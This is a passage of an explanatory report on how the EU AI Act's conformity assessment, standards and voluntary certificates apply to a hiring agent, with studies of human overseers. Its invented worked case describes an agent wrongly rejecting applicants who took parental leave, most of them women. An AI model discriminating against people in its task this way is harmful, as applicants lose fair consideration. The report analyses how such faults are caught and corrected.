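EN 18286 only recommends that staff be able to report concerns without reprisal, so a provider can follow the standard's requirements without protecting an engineer who reports that a manager is holding back an incident. Article 87 of the AI Act fills much of this gap by extending the EU's Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. The directive prohibits retaliation and requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. But a company has seven days to acknowledge a report made through this channel and up to three months to give feedback, which is far too slow when an agent is rejecting people every day. Staff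 therefore also need a faster escalation path, and can use the protected channel if someone blocks it.

### Worked timeline: applicants with parental leave

The following events and figures are invented. On Monday 13 March 2028, Duarte finds that the agent has proposed rejecting three applicants who meet the criteria for the job. All three have taken parental leave, and the agent gives "little recent experience" as the reason for each rejection. Duarte pauses the agent and calls Berg.

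Berg has the team search the logs of the previous four weeks. Of 8,000 applications, 160 mention parental leave. The agent proposed to reject 144 of these, or 90%, compared with 75% of all applicants. The four reviewers each spend about two and a half hours rereading the 144 applications. They find that 30 of the applicants met the criteria, so 21% of these proposals were wrong, compared with the usual 5%. Recruiters had already overruled the agent on 8 of the 30. The other 22 applicants, 19 of them women, were rejected.

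Berg's existing limit would not have revealed this, because the 22 wrong rejections amount to only 1.1 a day and Berg had accepted up to 3 a day in total. A limit on the number of errors does not show whether they fall mainly on one group, so the escalation path also needs a trigger for patterns in the errors.

| Date | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 March, 10:40 | Duarte | Pauses the agent and calls Berg |
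| 11:00 | Berg | Suspends the agent, has IT preserve the logs and starts the search |
| 16:30 | Berg, after legal advice | Treats the case as a serious incident and informs the software company, which confirms receipt |
| 17:00 | Berg | Informs the market surveillance authority |
| Tuesday 14 March | Software company | Saves a copy of the agent, checks for the same pattern at other employers and warns them |
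| Wednesday 15 March | Software company | Sends an initial report; last permitted day if the infringement is widespread |
| Wednesday 22 March | Authority | Must have taken appropriate measures, seven days after receiving the report |
| Tuesday 28 March | Software company | Last permitted day for the report if the infringement is not widespread |
| Monday 3 April | Berg | Restarts the corrected agent |

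Berg decides for the employer whether this is a serious incident, and the product compliance lead decides for the software company. The Act gives neither company the final say. If Berg decides that it is serious and the compliance lead disagrees, Berg must still inform the authority, because the employer has its own duty under Article 26(5).

There are good arguments on both sides. EU law on equal treatment in employment prohibits rules that look neutral but put one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good reason. Rejecting people because of parental leave mostly affects women, so the case is close to the Commission's example of gender. On the other hand, 22 people may not count as large scale. The number could be much higher across all the software company's customers, but Berg cannot know this on the first afternoon.

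Berg should treat the incident as serious. The agent presents a risk to fundamental rights, so the employer has to suspend it and inform the authority whether or not the incident counts as serious. The classification mainly affects how quickly both companies must act, and an unnecessary early report does much less damage than a late one. For the same reason, the software company should send its initial report within two days, before it knows how many countries are involved.

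The authority passes the information to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the national equality body. Neither Article 26(5) nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the 22 applicants. The employer should contact them anyway, since they may otherwise accept other jobs or miss the time limit for a discrimination claim.

Interviews that the agent has already booked should go ahead, because cancelling them would harm a second group of applicants who did nothing wrong. Recruiters take over the calendar and complete any unfinished bookings by hand. They also offer interviews to the 22 applicants, which takes 16.5 hours at 45 minutes each. The employer makes no job offers for the affected vacancies until these interviews are over. If it has already filled a job, it usually cannot take the job away from the new employee, so it should offer the rejected applicant a similar vacancy,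 if it has one, and get legal advice on compensation.

Before the restart, the software company explains the cause and the correction, and the employer tests the new version. One suitable test uses 100 old applications from people who met the criteria and had taken parental leave. The employer makes a copy of each application without the leave and compares the agent's proposals for the two versions. If the agent still treated 3% of such applicants differently, the test would have only about a 5% chance of finding no difference. If the test finds no difference, Berg restarts the agent, and the team compares rejection rates for parents every week for the first three months.

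## How a conformity assessment checks oversight and governance

Berg's team found the parental leave fault only after the agent had started rejecting people. A conformity assessment happens before the agent goes on the market, when there are no real rejections to examine, so the assessor has to judge from documents, tests and the provider's organisation whether people will be able to notice and correct such a fault. The recruitment agent's assessor will normally be an employee of the software company that built it.

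### Which procedure applies

Article 43 assigns each kind of high-risk system to a procedure. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment, the provider must follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider can also hire an outside auditor, but the auditor's report will not be a certificate under the Act.

Stricter rules apply to the biometric systems listed in point 1 of Annex III. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are late or inadequate. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system under Annex VII. The only cited standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and not the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so as of December 2026 a company that wants to sell an agent that recognises faces at a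 distance needs a notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

An agent in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, is assessed using the procedure in that product's own law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as it stood before July 2026, when only some of Annex VII's provisions on technical documentation also applied. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces adds an assessment of the quality management system and later audits. An outside body will therefore normally examine the accountability framework of a company whose safety agent controls an infusion pump, but nobody outside the software company has to examine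 its framework before the recruitment agent goes on sale.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that the procedures borrowed from product law do not adequately address risks specific to AI. They also mention the common criticism that notified bodies are private companies under contract to the providers they assess. This weakness is greater under internal control, because the assessor and the developers have the same employer.

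The Commission can extend Annex VII to recruitment and the other Annex III uses through a delegated act, without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### How many notified bodies exist

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act, and no official total appears to have been published by early December 2026. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* presents the German testing company as the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act. The accreditation covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, a trade-press report from March 2026, describes the company as the first officially authorised to carry out such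 assessments. But accreditation only confirms that a laboratory is competent, and neither page proves that a national authority has designated DEKRA as a notified body.

The recitals to the European Union's amending regulation cite the slow creation of national assessment frameworks as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Bodies that already assess products under Section A of Annex I have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. That deadline is only about six months before the high-risk rules for those products take effect, so manufacturers may have to wait for an assessment.

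A notified body may assess only the types of AI it is designated for. The new Annex XIV lists codes for these types, and "Agentic AI" falls under AIH 0401, the code for emerging technologies. A laboratory designated for ordinary face recognition might therefore be unable to assess an agent that recognises a face and then decides by itself whom to alert.

### Annex VI and Annex VII step by step

| Stage | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
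|---|---|---|
| Submission | Nothing goes to an outside body | The provider applies for an assessment of its quality management system and of the system's technical documentation |
| Quality management system | The provider verifies that it complies with Article 17 | The notified body assesses it and gives a reasoned decision |
| The AI system | The provider examines the technical documentation against the legal requirements | The notified body examines the documentation and can demand more evidence or tests |
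| Development process | The provider verifies that the process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation | The notified body can visit the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system |
| Decision | The provider signs the EU declaration of conformity | The notified body issues or refuses a certificate; with a certificate, the provider signs the declaration |
| Follow-up | No outside audit, but authorities can check the system | Periodic audits, with a report each time and further tests if necessary |

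Under Annex VI, the recruitment agent's assessor first compares the company's quality management documents with the list in Article 17, then reads the technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets each requirement, including Article 14. Finally, the assessor checks that the company builds and monitors the agent as the documentation describes. If the documentation states that a recruiter must open the CV before confirming a rejection, but the released version has a "confirm all" button, the agent fails this last check.

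Annex VI does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers or to write a report. The software company should still choose someone who did not build the agent and have them record the evidence for each conclusion. Otherwise, in 2028 the company may have a signed declaration but no one who remembers why it considered the oversight measures sufficient.

The provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration. Because the recruitment agent processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the agent complies with EU data protection law, which the assessor does not have to examine under Annex VI. The signatory should therefore get a separate data protection review before signing. The provider then adds a digital CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and registers the agent in the EU database with a copy of the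 declaration.

Under Annex VII, the provider must declare that it has not sent the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also inform one another of refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to keep trying until one accepts. The notified body can get full access to training and test data where relevant and necessary. If the provider's tests are not good enough, the body must carry out suitable tests itself. It can examine the trained model only after the other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.

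A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The Act does not specify how often the "periodic" audits must take place.

### Published assessment methods

Neither annex contains audit questions, so an assessor has to find or write them.

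*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method that divides the checks into controls, which examine procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. It lists seven checks for human agency and oversight, including whether a person can take over at any time, whether the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and whether tamper-evident logs record the system's actions.

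All seven items are controls, so an assessor could complete this part of the list without measuring whether recruiters notice wrong proposals or stop the agent in time. Buscemi and colleagues do not regard their list as exhaustive, and an assessor of the recruitment agent should add tests of both.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed checklist for recruitment. Developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, it turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 items and 488 questions. At half an hour per question, answering them all would take one person 244 hours, or about six working weeks.

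Several of the questions on the list cover more than whether a stop button exists. They ask which oversight measure addresses each risk, what workload limits make timely intervention possible, and which drills or usability studies show that overseers can detect anomalies and stop the system. The list does not cover Article 17, so the assessor needs other questions for the accountability framework. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the list to future work, so there is no evidence yet that systems assessed with it are safer.

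### What an assessor can read, ask and try out

The following table applies these ideas to the software company. The last column separates what the law requires from what auditors usually do.

| Item | Documents to read | Questions, samples and demonstrations | Failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability framework | Roles and approval powers for each part of the quality management system | Ask who approved the confirmation screen; compare a sample of approvals with the listed roles | A task without a responsible person, or approvals by people without the power to give them | Article 17 requires the framework; interviews and samples are audit practice |
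| Oversight measures | Assessment of the measures needed, instructions for use, signed test reports | Have a recruiter overrule a proposal and stop the agent | A known risk without an adequate measure, or a measure that does not work in the released version | Article 14 and Annex IV require the measures and documents; under Annex VI, the live demonstration is audit practice |
| Competence of the provider's staff | Job requirements, training records and test results | Ask the engineer who signed a test report to repeat the test | The engineer cannot explain which result would have been a failure | EN 18286, if the company follows it; otherwise mainly audit practice |
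| Escalation procedure | Procedures for serious incidents and contact with authorities | Run an exercise with an invented complaint | Nobody on duty can disable the agent, or the report would miss the legal deadline | Article 17 requires the procedures; the exercise is audit practice |

A demonstration can reveal faults that the documents don't show. To check the stop function, the assessor could have a test version of the agent book interviews, then stop it after it sends an invitation but before it adds the calendar entry. The agent passes if it reaches its safe state and the unfinished booking appears on the recruiters' list. It fails if it sends another email, even if the manual describes the function well. The assessor should also instruct the agent to continue after the stop, because recital 73 of the Act calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override.

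Sampling is useful for checking approvals. Suppose that 10% of the software company's design changes lack approval from the right person. A random sample of 30 changes would include at least one such change about 96% of the time. If only 2% lack approval, the chance falls to about 45%. A sample without faults is therefore good evidence that the problem is uncommon, but weak evidence that it never occurs.

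To test the escalation procedure, the assessor could call the company's emergency number at ten on a Tuesday evening, posing as an employer whose agent is rejecting all parents. The exercise measures how long it takes until someone confirms the message and an engineer disables the test version. It should also establish who could send an initial report by Thursday, since the two-day limit may apply. Punzi and colleagues also ask what happens if the first attempt to contact the authority fails, which many companies would probably overlook.

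Some faults are easy to correct, such as a role list that still names an engineer who left last month. Auditors usually call this a minor nonconformity, although the Act has no such grades. But an agent that nobody can stop does not meet Article 14, and the company must not sign the declaration until it has fixed the problem.

The assessor will know less about the AI model inside the agent. The Act requires the model maker to give the software company general information, such as the model's intended tasks, the format of its inputs and the origin of its training data. Only the AI Office and national authorities can request the fuller description of design choices and training methods. Punzi and colleagues conclude that this can leave a provider without the evidence it needs, although the provider remains responsible for the whole system. A contract with the model maker can reduce the problem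 if the software company has enough bargaining power.

Otherwise the assessor has to examine the model from the outside. One method is to remove a single feature from a CV and see whether the agent's proposal changes. Testing parental leave this way would probably have revealed the fault before the first sale, but only if someone had thought to do it. An assessment can easily miss a form of discrimination that nobody at the company anticipated.

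### Why the employer's records fall outside

Article 3(20) limits conformity assessment to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and Annexes VI and VII add the provider's quality management system. Deployers must assign competent overseers under Article 26, which is in Section 3. The employer's rota and Ines Duarte's training record therefore normally fall outside the assessment. A notified body could not demand to see them either, because its right of access covers the provider's premises, not its customers' offices.

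The assessor can still check whether employers can realistically do what the software company asks of them. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the measures left to the deployer are appropriate and feasible. Suppose the company instructs recruiters to open every CV, which takes four minutes per rejection, but promises in its sales brochure that one recruiter can handle 300 rejections a day. In six productive hours, that recruiter would have 72 seconds for each. The brochure helps define the agent's intended purpose, so this contradiction is a fault in the provider's own material.

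The conformity assessment remains valid even if the instructions correctly call for four reviewers and the employer hires only one, so a CE marking on the agent is not evidence that anyone at the employer reads the CVs.

Several others can examine the employer's records:

- The market surveillance authority can check from December 2027 whether the employer complies with Article 26.
- The data protection authority can investigate whether applicants received rejections without real human involvement.
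- A court can consider the records if a rejected applicant sues.
- The employer's internal audit department can inspect them at any time, and the software company can if the contract allows it.
- A private certification body can include them in a voluntary audit.

None of these checks has to happen before the agent starts work. A small employer may never be checked unless somebody complains, and an applicant who doesn't know that the agent made a mistake is unlikely to complain. Public authorities face slightly more scrutiny because they must register their use of the agent in the EU database, with a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. The public can read this entry for the recruitment agent.

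This gap is understandable, because the software company may sell to 200 employers and cannot inspect each one's rota before the first sale. But it means nobody has to assess in advance the part of human oversight that depends most on people.

### When one organisation is both provider and deployer

An employer that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name has to carry out the internal control. The legal definition stays the same, so Duarte's training record does not become part of the technical documentation. But the employer can no longer argue that it does not know who the overseers will be.

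Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to suit the context of use, which the employer knows in detail. If the employer has one recruiter to check 300 rejections a day, an assessor can hardly conclude that a manual check of each rejection is suitable. The assessor should therefore read the rota and training records as evidence, even though Annex VI does not mention them. The accountability framework should also connect the developers with the recruitment department, so that it is clear who must act if recruiters find a fault.

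An employer that builds its own agent gains access to better evidence but loses an outside view. If it bought the agent from a separate provider, it would at least have a commercial reason to question the provider's claims. The employer would be wise to have someone outside both the development team and the recruitment department carry out the assessment.

### What the citation of EN 18286 gives a provider

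The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, which makes the first step of Annex VI easier. If the software company meets the standard's requirements, authorities should presume that its quality management system complies with the corresponding parts of Article 17. Because the presumption comes from following the standard, the company needs records showing that it has done so, but not a certificate.

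The Act does not clearly extend the presumption of conformity to Article 17. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 and for the duties of model makers, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The July 2026 amendment changed Article 40(2) to refer to a presumption of conformity with both sections, but left the list in Article 40(1) unchanged. Authorities will probably accept the presumption for Article 17, because the citation would otherwise have little purpose. A company that faces a fine should still be ready to show directly how it meets each point of Article 17.

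A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only where its Annex ZA links a clause to the legal provision it supports. Recommendations, such as EN 18286's advice that staff should be able to report concerns without reprisal, give no presumption.

The most important gap in EN 18286's coverage is Article 14. The standard can help the software company show that it has a sound procedure for designing oversight measures, but not that the measures work. For example, an engineer may follow the standard when testing the confirmation screen, signing the report and getting the right manager's approval. But if the screen shows only the agent's summary and hides the fact that the last page of a CV is missing, recruiters will still confirm wrong rejections.

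An employer that buys the agent gains no presumption about its own overseers either.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the changed system stays with its current user. Changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Under Article 43(4), this also applies to systems that continue to learn, if the technical documentation describes the planned changes.

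The following classifications are judgements, because the Commission's final guidance on them is missing.

| Change to the recruitment agent | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to a second calendar program, as planned in the documentation | Probably not | The provider has already assessed this kind of connection |
| New tool that searches applicants' social media | Very likely | The agent uses new personal data and could discriminate in new ways |
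| Memory that stores recruiters' corrections and uses them in later proposals | Likely, unless the documentation sets limits and tests for it | The agent's judgements change as people use it |
| New underlying model | Depends on the plan and the test results | The new model may reject different people |
| Use for promotions as well as recruitment | Yes, unless the first assessment included it | The intended purpose changes |

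The new model is the most difficult case because it may be better on average but worse for one group. Punzi and colleagues cite replacing the underlying model as an example of a potentially substantial modification. If the software company replaced the model four times a year and answered all 488 questions each time, it would need 976 hours a year, so it has a strong reason to plan for replacements in the first assessment.

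A plan that merely reserves the right to change the model would not be enough. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical solutions that keep the agent compliant. The software company could, for example, keep a fixed set of old applications and have experienced recruiters judge each one in advance. A new model would then have to meet these invented conditions:

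- Of 1,000 proposed rejections, at most 62 are wrong.
- Removing parental leave or another protected characteristic from a CV does not change the proposals beyond a limit set in advance.
- Recruiters can still overrule proposals and stop the agent.
- The company can restore the old model within an hour.

The limit of 62 errors allows for chance. A model with the usual error rate of 5% would make 50 errors on average and fail this condition about 4% of the time, while one with an error rate of 8% would pass about 2% of the time. The company also has to replace some of the old applications regularly, because developers may otherwise adjust the agent to this set.

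Under internal control, the software company itself decides whether a change is substantial, and it saves money if it decides the change is not. Under Annex VII, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. The software company can partly make up for the lack of outside review by recording who proposed each change, who approved it, which tests it passed and why the company did not consider it substantial. An assessor or authority can later check a sample of these decisions.

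### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An agent's behaviour can also change gradually during use without anyone deciding to change it. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The paper links this problem to the definition of a substantial modification, because it is hard to distinguish adaptation the provider expected from a change that requires a new assessment.

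This argument is convincing for an agent whose changes nobody can reconstruct. If the recruitment agent rejected 75% of applicants in January and 85% in June, the software company would have to find out whether the agent or the applicants had changed. If it could not, it could not justify claiming that the agent on the market is still the one it assessed. It would also find it difficult to meet the Article 15 requirement that a system perform consistently throughout its life.

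But this conclusion does not apply to every agent. Drift in the recruitment agent would most likely come from an unannounced update to the underlying model, a changed tool, or a memory that grows with use. The software company can ask the model maker for a fixed version, record the version of every tool, and either switch off the memory or store it in a form that people can read and delete. If the model maker refuses to offer a fixed version or announce updates, the software company should choose another model for a high-risk use.

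The company can also check for drift directly, for example by giving the agent the same 400 old applications every week. Because language models can answer the same question differently, suppose 8 of the 400 proposals usually differ from the previous week's. If 20 differ one week, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the company should investigate before the agent continues. It should also compare each week's results with those from the original assessment, since small weekly changes can add up. This method detects a change but does not explain it, and it can miss a fault that affects only a few applicants.

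According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider's basic task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The company can compare the agent with this inventory after an update. If the logs then contain a connection that is not in the inventory, the company knows the agent is no longer exactly the one it assessed.

The analysis dates from April 2026 and relies partly on drafts of the standards. No authority has had to decide the question for recruitment agents, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply to them. Until an authority decides, a provider that cannot trace its agent's changes should assume it cannot sign the declaration of conformity.

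## Voluntary certificates for organisations and agents

When the employer buys the recruitment agent, the seller issues the declaration of conformity. Before December 2027 the employer may not receive a declaration at all, and an agent outside the high-risk class, such as one that only reserves meeting rooms, never needs one. A buyer who wants an outside opinion therefore has to ask for a voluntary certificate.

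A certificate can also save work. If the software company has 200 customers and each spends 40 hours examining the agent, they spend 8,000 hours in total, mostly on the same questions. One auditor could answer most of these questions in a few hundred hours. But all 200 customers then depend on the same auditor, and if the auditor misses a problem, they may all miss it too.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

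ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Organisations that use AI without developing it can also obtain the certificate. The certificate is therefore useful for the employer, whose rota and training records normally fall outside the conformity assessment. An auditor for the standard could ask to see both.

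Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities, as the consultancy site ISO 42001 Consultant explains. The clause does not require a named owner for each agent, so the employer could meet it without giving anyone Anna Berg's role. Clause 7.2, on competence, follows the same four steps as ISO 9001. It would apply to the four reviewers if the employer includes recruitment in the scope of its management system.

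The standard also lists a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's AI, and the accompanying guidance advises protecting people who use this process from reprisals. But the process is one of the controls in Annex A, so an organisation can leave it out if it justifies doing so. A buyer should therefore ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the chosen controls and the reasons for any exclusions.

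The ISO 42001 certification audit has two stages, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then examines how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

Auditors look at samples, so they may never examine the recruitment agent. If the employer runs 40 agents and the auditor picks 5 at random, the recruitment agent has a 12.5% chance of being included. Over three audits with separate samples, that chance rises to 33%. A good auditor would choose the riskier agents first, which improves these odds, but the standard doesn't require anyone to test a particular agent.

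ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such bodies, by adding requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and on how long an audit must take. The general standard prohibits a certification body from certifying a management system after advising the client on how to build it. Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies follow these rules and observe some of their audits. Since unaccredited companies also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, a buyer should check who accredited the certification body.

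### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up described in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) as a seller of insurance for agents. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements on subjects such as security, reliability and accountability. AIUC reproduces them, marking some as optional, in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

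To meet the accountability requirement, a company must list the changes to its agent that need formal approval, name a lead for each, and keep the approval with its supporting evidence. These changes include a new model, a removed safeguard, and any change that moves test results by 10%. The records would help the company show why it did not treat a change as a substantial modification. But each lead is accountable only for that change, and the requirement does not make anyone accountable for the agent's daily operation.

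The company must also write failure plans with accountable owners for security breaches, harmful outputs, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The plan for harmful outputs covers outputs that cause "significant customer harm". The company's customer is the employer, so a plan could satisfy this wording without mentioning applicants, such as the 22 whom recruiters rejected in the parental leave case. The company should name applicants in the plan.

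AIUC-1 differs most from the AI Act on human oversight. It has requirements for alerts that flag high-risk outputs for human review and for ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent, but AIUC describes both as optional. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, and none of the 51 requirements covers training for overseers. A recruitment agent could therefore hold an AIUC-1 certificate and still fail Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override and stop a high-risk system.

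AIUC-1 is much stronger on testing. Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs (including bias), hallucinations and unauthorised tool use. According to Schellman, one of the audit firms, certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. The company also undergoes a full reassessment every year.

The frequency matters because agents change quickly. In the parental leave case, the agent's fault led to 22 wrong rejections in four weeks. At that rate, it would affect up to about 71 people between two quarterly tests and 286 between two annual audits. But a test finds such a fault only if someone looks for it. The software company can have testers cover more risks by adding them to its own list, but it is unlikely to list a form of discrimination it has not thought of.

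A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data flows. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for these details, as well as the model versions and the latest quarterly test results. If the recruitment agent had no access to email when the auditor examined it, the certificate is poor evidence about the version that writes to applicants.

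### What a points system can hide

A small scheme called Agent Certified gives each agent a score out of 100. Future Proof Intelligence publishes the scoring rules in its *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) and also carries out the assessments.

Neither the methodology nor the page about its publisher (Future Proof Intelligence, 2026) lists a registered company, an address or a responsible person. That alone is reason for a buyer not to rely on the mark, but the published scoring rules still illustrate a general problem.

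The assessor scores seven dimensions from 0 to 10 and multiplies each score by a weight. Governance, which includes the named owner and board minutes, has a weight of 16. Escalation falls under "AI Integration", which has a weight of 12. If the recruitment agent scored 7 on every dimension, it would get 70 points. If its alerts went to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, the assessor might reduce AI Integration to 4, which would lower the total to 66.4. Raising Governance from 7 to 9 through better policies and board minutes would then bring the total to 69.6, which rounds to 70.

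The scheme's minimum scores are meant to prevent this. An agent needs at least 35 points and a 4 on every dimension for the "Certified" level, and 55 points and a 6 on every dimension for "Advanced". The recruitment agent would therefore drop to Certified. But a worked example in the methodology contradicts this rule by rating a customer service chatbot Advanced despite a 5 on one dimension. In another example, a financial recommendation agent "with limited oversight" scores 50 and is Certified.

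Minimum scores also do not help when the weakness lies within a dimension. The assessor gives AI Integration one score covering logs, user identities, approvals and escalation, so excellent logs could keep it at 6 despite the neglected inbox. The operator can publish only the level and the total, so a buyer should ask for the full report and read the part on escalation.

The scheme does rank evidence sensibly. Future Proof Intelligence puts records of actual oversight, such as logged overrides, first, then training records, then test records, then written procedures. An employer could use the same ranking when reviewing its own files.

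### How the certificates compare

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Agent Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | An organisation's AI management system | Identified agents and the controls around them | An agent in use and its operator's controls |
| Assessor | A certification body, normally under an accreditation body's supervision | Auditors accredited by AIUC; AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate | The scheme's own publisher |
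| Evidence | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Evidence of controls and tests of the agent | Documents, settings and logs from the operator |
| Validity | Three years, with annual audits | Annual reassessment, with tests at least every three months | Twelve months |
| Presumption of conformity | None | None | None |

None of these certificates replaces a conformity assessment or gives a presumption of conformity. A provider can currently gain that presumption only for its quality management, by following EN 18286, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. An organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its work for EN 18286. But Lumenova AI's *A Summary of EN 18286:2026* (2025), last updated before that citation, notes that the annex linking the two standards matches their clauses but does not treat their requirements as equivalent.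 The AI Act does provide for a presumption based on certain EU cybersecurity certificates, but only for its cybersecurity requirements.

A voluntary certificate can still serve as evidence. If an authority investigates the employer, a recent audit of its training records could help show that it took its duties seriously. The authority can examine the records itself and reach a different conclusion.

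For the recruitment agent, the most useful combination would be an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the employer that covers recruitment, and AIUC-1 tests of the agent that include both optional oversight requirements. The employer would still need to check its own configuration because, as AIUC warns, a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

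### When the assessed company pays

The software company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on the security controls of service companies.

AIUC has further conflicts of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and recommends that buyers also accept equivalent methods from others.

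AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This is plausible for a data leak that leads to a large claim. It is much less convincing for recruitment, where wrongly rejected applicants rarely learn of the mistake and so rarely make claims that would cost the insurer money.

Experimental evidence indicates that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true values were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors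 at random, paid them from a central pool and had some measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The same reform might work less well for AI agents, because the quality of human oversight is harder to remeasure than pollution. None of the three certificates uses random assignment or a central pool. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to the repeated measurements, because accreditation bodies observe some audits. It also bans assessors from advising clients, which removes one conflict of interest. Its assessors are therefore more independent than those under AIUC-1, although the AIUC-1 tests reveal more about the agent.

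A certificate can still be useful when the assessed company pays for it. Companies also pay the notified bodies that assess them, and an auditor who tests the stop function may find a fault that the developers overlooked. But the employer should also arrange one test that the software company neither pays for nor designs. Before buying the agent, the employer could submit 100 old applications from suitable people who had taken parental leave, once with the leave mentioned and once with it removed, and compare the agent's proposals.

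## How well human overseers perform

To stay within Anna Berg's limit of 3 wrong rejections a day, the recruiters have to catch 80% of the agent's errors. In studies of similar roles, most people caught a much smaller share.

### Professionals and discriminatory recommendations

The experiment closest to the worked example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money.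 The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well at these tasks.

One group of 460 people decided without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 used a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

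Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians. In the Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Yet even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Apparently, people can ignore much of a system's advice and their decisions can still reflect its discrimination, because a small influence in the same direction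 adds up over many decisions.

For Berg, a high rate of overruled proposals is therefore poor evidence of good oversight, because recruiters who overrule 10% of the agent's rejections may be overruling the wrong ones.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer can write the guidance quickly, but feedback is much harder to provide in recruitment because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

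### When people follow biased advice closely

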